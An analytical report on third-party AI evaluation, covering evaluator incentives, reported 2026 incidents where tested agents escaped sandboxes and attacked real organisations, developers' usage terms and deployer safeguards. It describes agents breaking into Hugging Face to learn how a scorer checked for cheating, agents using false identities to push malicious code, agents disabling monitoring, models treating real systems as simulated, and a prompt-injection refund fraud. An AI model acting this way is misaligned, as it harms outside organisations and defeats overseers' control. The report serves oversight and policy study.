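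| Arrangement | Expected loss from softening | Expected loss from plain reporting | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and chooses | 10% × $30m = $3m | 40% × $10m = $4m | Softening |
| Same, but a second team rechecks some of the work, which doubles the chance of discovery | 20% × $30m = $6m | 40% × $10m = $4m | Plain reporting |
| A fund pays, but the developer still chooses | 10% × $30m = $3m | 40% × $10m = $4m | Softening |
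| A fund pays and assigns evaluators at random | 10% × $30m = $3m | 0% × $10m = $0 | Plain reporting |

Paying evaluators from a fund doesn't remove the penalty for an unfavorable evaluation if the developer still chooses the evaluator, because the evaluator loses the fund's money when the developer picks someone else. Assigning evaluators at random removes the penalty only if the developer can't retaliate in another way, such as by restricting the evaluator's access next time.

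Few evaluators would do this calculation, and many would report a serious flaw whatever the consequences for them. But the market can produce the same result without it. If developers rehire lenient evaluators more often than strict ones, lenient evaluators will win business from strict ones, even if every evaluator writes exactly what it believes.

A reputation for rigour is valuable to an evaluator if donors, governments or large customers reward it. If the evaluator's only customers are a few developers, the most profitable reputation may be for being easy to work with.

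### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator.

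The researchers took 473 plants and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system. The rest carried on as before. The new system made several changes at once:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
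- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference is unlikely to have come from the quality of the auditors.

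These plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This was a modest improvement, equal to about a fifth of the amount by which plants typically differ from one another. It probably depended on the regulator's ability to punish the most serious violations once it knew about them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, or the higher fee might have mattered more than it seems.

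The lesson applies only partly to AI. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their numbers, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything like this. A second team can also measure a chimney's emissions, whereas two good evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. So the same reforms might improve AI evaluations less, and back-checks would be harder to interpret. Still, the experiment shows that changing who selects, pays and checks an assessor can change both the reports and how the assessed companies behave.

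### Credit ratings and ratings shopping

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until around 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, partly because investors could easily share ratings with others who hadn't paid. Any deployer can likewise read published AI evaluations for free, which helps explain why deployers don't fund them.

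Charging issuers seems to have made ratings more generous. Moody's began doing so a few years before its rival Standard & Poor's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's made the same change in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The comparison isolates the effect of who pays unusually well, although it wasn't a randomised experiment.

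Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of securities built from American home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which the US Congress set up, found that Moody's gave that grade to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it gave that grade that year were later downgraded. Payment by issuers was one cause. The agencies also relied on poor models, and house prices fell much further than most people expected.

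Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that ratings can be inflated even when every agency reports honestly. In their model, agencies make errors, and the issuer sees several ratings and publishes the best one, so the published ratings are too high on average. Ratings differ more for complex assets, so the issuer gains more by shopping around.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a given flaw, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires one at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. AI models are complex enough for honest results to differ widely, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4 showed. There is no public evidence that developers commission evaluations and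 withhold the unfavourable ones, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if they did. A public list of every evaluation a developer has commissioned would make withholding them much harder.

Reputation alone does not reliably keep evaluators honest. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) find in a model that credit rating agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take ratings on trust and when the agencies have less to lose from being caught. Both tend to happen in a boom, when there is plenty of new business and few borrowers default. The AI industry is growing very fast, so reputation may restrain its evaluators least when reliance on their work is most widespread.

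### What each remedy would copy

| Remedy | What it copies from Gujarat | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund that pays but does not select | Payment from a central pool | The developer can still choose a lenient evaluator |
| A pooled fund that pays and selects | Payment from a central pool; the plant's loss of choice, though not the random draw | The fund may come to depend on its contributors |
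| Random assignment alone | Random assignment | The developer still pays, and can dispute the bill or limit access |
| Government payment | Payment by someone other than the client | The developer can still choose, unless the government does |
| A ban on other business with the client | Nothing | The evaluator can still depend on its fee |

Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. Developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels meant roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set eligibility rules for evaluators, and select and pay them. It would also rotate evaluators after a set period so that none grew too close to one company. Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a joint association to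 inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

The proposal gets the important part right by having the fund choose evaluators as well as pay them. But the contributions may be too small. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year alongside Accenture, which is four times the top of the range, although that money is for capacity-building, which covers more than evaluation fees. Basing the levy on capital spending is also awkward, because a developer that rents its computing power could pay much less than one that owns its data centres.

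Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable assessors, as in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of private AI evaluators, which often specialise in a particular risk. A biosecurity team would be the wrong choice to look for hidden aims in a model, so a fund could instead draw at random from the qualified organisations in each subject. Even with only two organisations in the draw, a developer could not count on getting the more lenient one. The developer could vet both for security beforehand, as long as it could not reject one after the draw.

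Random assignment is also likely to meet resistance. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law required only that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, study the idea. The Commission studied it but did not adopt it.

Governments can fund evaluations in more than one way. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests that a government develops itself, tests it develops with contractors and tests that outsiders develop with government grants, as well as tests that AI companies develop. State-funded institutes already carry out evaluations. With government funding, the evaluator does not depend on the developer's fees. But a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and an evaluator on a government grant still has to ask the developer for access to the model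 unless the law guarantees it.

The case for banning other business rests largely on Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, which suggests that Accenture's size would not be enough to protect its judgement. In 2002 the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

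The evidence beyond Enron is mixed. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on auditing shows such incentives systematically favour management. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. They thought fear of lawsuits and lost reputation kept auditors honest. AI evaluators have much less to fear from lawsuits so far, so a ban is probably more useful for them than for accountants. But it would exclude most large consultancies, which increasingly make their money by installing AI, and the field lacks the staff they have. A reasonable compromise would be to let such firms do narrow technical tests and leave the overall judgement to evaluators that sell no other services.

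Back-checks may have been essential in Gujarat, but none of these remedies includes them. In an AI back-check, a second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same model version, with the same tools and computing budget. The developer would have to keep that version available and give both teams equal access. This would cost far less than a complete second evaluation, and it could begin before anyone agrees on a fund.

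## What the 2026 testing accidents changed

Contracts between developers and evaluators mostly protect the developer's secrets and the evaluator's freedom to publish. In summer 2026 it became clear that people outside both organisations need protection too, because AI models had broken into the systems of companies that had no part in the tests.

### How a safety test can cause harm

To test a model's hacking ability, testers instruct it to break into a target. They usually switch off the filters that would stop a customer from using the model this way, because they want to measure everything it can do. They rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the attack away from real systems. If the sandbox has a gap, a capable model with few restraints could attack those systems.

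Testers sometimes give models internet access on purpose. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers have it. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually in two or three days, which is too little time for anyone to read all the transcripts closely.

Several developers use the same evaluator, Irregular, so one mistake in its sandbox can affect all of them. Suppose a fault leads to a real attack once per 20,000 runs on average, and Irregular does 5,000 runs for each of four developers. Each developer has about a 22% chance that its model attacks someone, but the chance of at least one attack across all four is about 63%. Irregular says the rate in its own tests is below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

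An evaluator that works with several developers can also spread a warning among them. Anthropic told Irregular about a problem on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a related case two days later. Meta also learned of its own case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious accident happened in one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to May, when an internal team saw AI agents reaching the internet and using an unauthorised message board. In early July the agents caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they fixed the security faults they knew about and let the tests resume.

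By 11 July, about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

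The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

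### The breaches in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner in all three. OpenAI and Meta soon disclosed cases of their own.

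| Model | Who ran or built the test | When it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Disclosed 21 July | Private data and credentials taken from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Irregular | Disclosed 30 July | User data downloaded and records deleted at a real company |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Irregular | Disclosed 30 July | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems |
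| An internal Anthropic model | Irregular | Disclosed 30 July | Break-in at one company, which the model then abandoned |
| An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | The same partner | Happened in January, found in August | Break-ins at outside organisations |
| OpenAI models | Irregular | Disclosed 4 August | Break-in at one website |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Disclosed 5 August | Break-in at an unnamed company |
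| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Disclosed 4 August | 19 unauthorised actions, with no known harm |

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* attributes every incident disclosed before its publication to Irregular's test environment. This is wrong for the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked from OpenAI's own infrastructure. ITPro also found Google on Irregular's customer list, but that doesn't show that a Google model broke into anything.

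### How each party assigned blame

Meta blamed Irregular, saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model internet access (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026, a Reuters story). OpenAI (2026) also described a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment, but promised to review its own approach to outside testing. Anthropic cited a misunderstanding with Irregular, said that either company could have caught it, and promised to fix the problems as if it alone were responsible.

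Irregular accepted that it had left internet access open by mistake. It had also given a fictional target a name that matched a real website, which it attributed to "human oversight".

Meta's explanation leaves out the company's own role. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned its monitoring, containment and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. These questions are fair, because a developer that hands over a model without its usual protections ought to check where the model will run.

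Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how widespread the fault was. Irregular says all the disclosures concern one issue from a single test scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. A critic quoted by The Record objected that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing the scenario with the badly chosen name would not have been enough, because models could reach the internet from other scenarios too.

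None of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had alerted the company. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest case then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and doubted that the company's systems would ever have caught it. The January incident, which was discovered later, had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and the company found it while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

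Anthropic changed its mind about the models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The recreation was a simulation, so these rates may not hold on the real internet.

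### The British institute's 122 runs

AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, so its accident is useful evidence on whether models or misconfigurations were at fault. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

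Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that another had left behind. Still, Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in tests by two evaluators, so Irregular's mistake can't be the whole explanation.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and errors in some task instructions made those tasks appear impossible to complete within the rules. Its general security monitoring alerted staff on 28 July, who stopped the runs within an hour.

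### What METR and Redwood could investigate

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack gives a much better account of what the agents did than of why they were inclined to do it. In their six days at OpenAI, the researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data did not capture all the activity.

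OpenAI's terms excluded from METR's review the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI reported that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. This may well be part of the cause, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

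OpenAI made redactions and limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits for its experiments.

METR wants investigators looking for root causes to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The reader suggested that the law should require this after severe incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

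Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate the four Claude incidents, can see transcripts from outside the periods when they occurred, and can hear confidential information from employees. AISI intends to commission a METR review too. METR's terms may be improving, but relying on METR concentrates investigations in one organisation, as hacking tests were concentrated at Irregular. All three inquiries could miss the same problem if METR's methods don't detect it.

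### New security duties for evaluators

Companies caught up in the accidents first dealt with their own exposure. GitHub, which hosts software projects, helped AISI remove what AISI's agents had left there. According to Willison (2026), the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud provider, told Reuters that the agents had used a service one of Modal's customers had left open and had not compromised Modal itself. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that advisers to corporate security teams wanted a broader response and thought OpenAI had still not said which standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt.

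Anthropic offered one answer when it allowed outside hacking tests to resume. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- keep the model in a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins
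- confirm that each task has a solution
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules match the known causes well. Anthropic had incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access, which gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. If Claude had instead been told not to use the internet, that instruction would still have applied when the sandbox failed. Checking that tasks have solutions addresses a problem that both OpenAI and AISI found.

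The rules also take time to follow, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours. Unless developers extend the deadline, evaluators will have to run fewer tests or rush the checks. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally, but its August post does not explain how it verifies that outsiders comply.

### Matching security to access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, had published a more general approach in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) argues that developers restrict third-party access partly because there is no agreement on which security risks come with it. The paper draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

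The framework distinguishes six types of access, which range from sending a model queries to using its internals, its training data or the developer's computing infrastructure. A matrix rates how severe each of seven risks is for each type:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromise of credentials
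- access that continues after it should have ended.

Developers and evaluators can then choose technical, procedural or contractual protections for the risks that matter most, and the framework specifies which of them is responsible for each. For example, an evaluator who only sends queries might need an account that expires when the work ends. One who handles the model's internals might also have to work on the developer's premises. Matching protections to risks in this way is better than a single security standard, which would either keep small evaluators out of simple work or be too weak for the most sensitive work.

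However, most of the seven risks concern what outsiders might do to the developer's model or secrets, whereas in the 2026 accidents the models harmed other people. The accidents did not require Irregular to see a model's internals, so a rating based mainly on depth of access could have made its tests look fairly safe. A revised matrix should also account for which safeguards are off and what the model can reach. Hurel and colleagues expect the matrix to change and recommend updating it based on feedback.

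### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its testing. He alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims.

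The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. The other demands matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

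A central dispute is whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). OpenAI's timeline supports him, since staff saw agents reaching the internet in May. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

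Both sides in California's lawsuit against OpenAI rely on the company's own disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents could disable its monitoring, while OpenAI cites its publication of independent reports as evidence of good faith. If the suit succeeds largely because of what OpenAI volunteered, other developers may become more reluctant to invite evaluators in. A court could reduce that risk by giving developers credit for prompt disclosure.

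### Which changes have happened

Most of the evidence for change comes from the organisations that had the accidents. The table separates the changes they say they have made from those they had only promised when they published their accounts.

| Organisation | Reported as done | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stopped hacking tests, then resumed them under new rules; installed monitoring that blocks escape attempts | Closer checks on its testing partners |
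| OpenAI | Isolated the main model behind the attack; improved the security of its research systems | A review of its approach to outside testing |
| Irregular | Disabled the affected test; notified the organisations its tests had harmed | A white paper on safe testing; more manual review |
| AISI | Stopped the affected runs; published a technical report | Tighter internet controls; monitoring during tests |

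Anthropic gave dates for its halt and said which work had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relied on the company's post, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

The best evidence that a new safeguard works comes from Anthropic's test of its new live monitors on its own incidents, in which they reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic published that failure, which makes the favourable result more believable, but it has tested the live monitors only on behaviour it already knew about.

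## How developers' terms bind the companies that deploy their models

After release, a model runs inside products that other companies design and its developer never inspects. The developer influences those products mainly through its usage policy and the contracts that make the policy binding.

### One rule, from Anthropic to a landlord

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats approving, denying or ranking a rental application as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. Both requirements apply even if the model recommends accepting the applicant. Anthropic waives the review only for certain favourable decisions on insurance, healthcare and public benefits.

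Suppose a software company builds a tenant-screening tool on Claude and sells it to landlords. Anthropic's rule reaches the landlord in four steps:

1. The software company connects its tool to Claude through Anthropic's API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. It thereby accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate the Usage Policy.
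2. If the company buys through a reseller, the rule comes with the purchase. Carahsoft, which sells software to American government agencies, publishes versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms that keep the clauses on end users.
3. The software company writes the rule into its own terms with landlords.
4. The landlord has someone review each ranking and tells applicants about the AI.

The third step is the least certain, because Anthropic does not dictate the terms of its customers' contracts. But it gives customers a strong financial reason to include the rule. If a landlord breaks the Usage Policy and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic, the software company has to defend Anthropic and pay any damages. Anthropic's terms normally limit each side's liability to the fees from the past 12 months, but the limit does not cover this duty, so a company that spent $20,000 on Claude could owe many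 times that.

Businesses that use a model through a cloud provider can still have a contract with its developer. In March 2024, businesses that used Claude on Google's cloud agreed to terms directly with Anthropic (2024). Databricks, a data company, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its product documentation.

Copies of a developer's rules can go out of date. Donovan's *Third-Party Restrictions*, the documentation of a product that used OpenAI's GPT-3, passes on OpenAI's rules from late 2022, which OpenAI has since rewritten several times. A deployer can avoid this by linking to the developer's current policy, but its customers may then not notice when the rules change.

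The rule protects the applicant, who has no contract with Anthropic or the software company. If the landlord skips the review, the applicant can complain to Anthropic or look for a remedy in housing law, but probably won't know that a review was required.

### Which clauses flow down

A flow-down clause requires a customer to bind its own customers or suppliers to a duty it has accepted itself. Few of the developers' clauses do this explicitly. More often, the customer promises that its users will follow the developer's rules and must work out how to ensure that they do.

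OpenAI's *Service Terms* come closest to making customers pass the developer's terms on to their own users, because they require customers to hold end users to OpenAI's rules on synthetic voices. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* only require businesses with Claude workplace accounts to tell their staff which policies apply. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* addresses the company building the product and leaves that company to deal with its users.

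| Document | Wording | Does the duty flow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms" | In effect, because the customer answers for its users |
| Anthropic, service-specific terms | "Customer must inform its Users" that the Usage Policy applies | Only as a notice |
| OpenAI, services agreement of May 2025 | Customer "will not permit End Users to" break OpenAI's policies | In effect, because the customer must prevent breaches |
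| OpenAI, service terms | Customer must impose the voice rules on end users | Yes |
| Google, Gemini API terms | "you must comply with our Prohibited Use Policy" | Not in this clause |
| Google, Gemini API terms | No apps "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18" | No; it limits whom the deployer may serve |

OpenAI has since replaced the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a version that took effect on 1 January 2026.

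The human-review rule also shows how a developer can change every deployer's duties at once. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation about an individual. It therefore covers a company that screens job applicants for other employers, which the old rule might not have covered. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, similarly prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, employment and credit.

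Both developers can make exceptions for governments, and Anthropic's refusal to drop some of its limits led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

### How developers enforce the rules

When a deployer uses a developer's own API, every request passes through the developer's servers. Anthropic has a team that monitors this traffic for violations, and its filters can block some answers as the model produces them. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar process for businesses that use Google's models through its cloud.

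Monitoring works much better for some rules than for others. A developer can see a request to write malware in its traffic, but not whether a landlord's employee read a ranking before rejecting an applicant, because that happens outside the model. Anthropic can require a customer to help verify its identity and how it uses Claude, but in the rental example the customer is the software company, which may not know what the landlord did either. The rules on human review therefore depend heavily on deployers' honesty.

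If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. It can suspend a whole business because of one user's actions, and it accepts no liability for the losses. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement provided a narrower remedy. OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend the individual user, and could do so itself if the customer was slow. That seems fairer to the product's other users, but it works only if OpenAI can tell users apart.

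OpenAI used to check customers' products before they launched. In November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and began relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. The policy in force since 20 November 2026 requires prior approval for platforms that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models, and for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. A company doesn't need approval just to use a model in a feature of its own product. It makes sense to check platforms more closely because they can conceal which user is making which request.

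Published enforcement figures include little information about deployers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its policies, mostly groups such as scammers, hackers and covert propaganda operations. The number doesn't show how many businesses received a warning or lost access because their products broke the rules, so outsiders can't tell how often developers carry out the threat of suspension.

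### Graded access to Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI decides in advance who may use its models' most dangerous capabilities. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave only a small group of testers full access to the model's hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI did not name the organisations.

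OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced the two tiers of the access programme, Daybreak, in August. By late November, OpenAI's help page described the levels as follows.

| Level | Who can get it | What Astra does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Applies its normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders, including individuals who verify their identity | Applies its normal safeguards, though some older models refuse less |
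| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations that pass stricter checks | Refuses fewer requests, for example when a company tests its own network by attacking it |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. A large contract does not guarantee access. Even after approval, the usual safeguards apply until the customer switches to the reduced ones, which lowers the chance that someone uses the reduced ones by accident.

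OpenAI's Daybreak programme bars approved customers from reselling their access, building it into a product or letting outsiders use it, instead of allowing these uses under flow-down clauses. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for customer-facing work. The ban is the safer choice for hacking tools, because each additional intermediary would make it harder for OpenAI to know who was using them. Anthropic has programmes comparable to Daybreak for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

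OpenAI has been slower to widen access than it first suggested. In September it planned to offer more of Astra's abilities through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model was properly calibrated. More than two months later, only Daybreak Red customers had those additional abilities. OpenAI had a commercial reason to move faster, since it saw cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. The delay is modest evidence that the restriction was more than a formality, but OpenAI both sets the test for widening access and judges whether the test has been met.

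### What the deployer controls

A deployer makes many decisions that the developer can't make for it. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It decides which tools the model can use, such as a customer database or a payment system, and sets each tool's permissions. It also decides what to log and which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic holds customers responsible for everything their agents do through such tools.

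An online shop might use an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds, built on a software company's platform that uses a frontier model. A fraudster could write to the agent claiming that a parcel never came, and hide a line in the message saying that the manager has already approved the refund. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to pass off an outsider's text as an instruction.

| Safeguard | Who can operate it | How it helps |
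|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist prompt injection | Developer | The trick works less often |
| Looking for the same trick across many businesses | Developer | It can reveal a pattern that one shop would miss |
| Refund rules in the system prompt | Shop | The model usually follows them, but the fraudster may talk it out of them |
| Limits on refunds in the payment software | Shop or its payment company | They hold even if the model believes the fraudster |
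| Approval of large refunds | Shop's staff | A person can check whether the parcel arrived |
| Logs of messages and refunds | Platform records them; shop reads them | The shop can find and reverse fraudulent refunds |
| A way to stop the agent | Platform builds it; shop uses it | It ends an attack in progress |
| Telling customers that they are talking to AI | Shop | Anthropic requires it for agents that talk to the public |
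| Testing the complete agent | Shop and platform, or an evaluator they hire | It finds gaps between the parts |

The limits in the payment software, which don't depend on the model's judgement, matter most here. If the shop caps each refund at $50, a fraudster who makes 400 successful claims overnight can still take $20,000. If the shop also limits all automatic refunds to a total of $2,000 a day, it can lose no more than that before someone looks at the log.

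Anthropic already applies this principle to machinery. When Claude controls dangerous equipment without human approval, limits on things like speed and force must come from something "independent of model output". The policy has no such rule for payments. Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations doesn't include ordinary refunds, so the shop doesn't have to have a person review them. OpenAI's list includes "financial activities and credit", which might cover a large refund. In practice, the shop has to decide for itself how much money to trust the agent with.

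The terms that hinder independent researchers can also hinder deployers. For example, a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds has to try to trick the agent to find out whether fraudsters can. But OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards, and Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection without its permission. OpenAI does allow model evaluation, and a developer would have little reason to punish a shop for attacking its own agent. Still, a careful deployer would ask for written permission, and developers could make that unnecessary by expressly allowing customers to test their own products.

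### What deployers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines how much companies publish about their agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that could act with little supervision, were available to the public and had many users or a significant company behind them. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a web browser, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information as of 31 December 2025, without testing the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

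Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across the 30 agents.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) |

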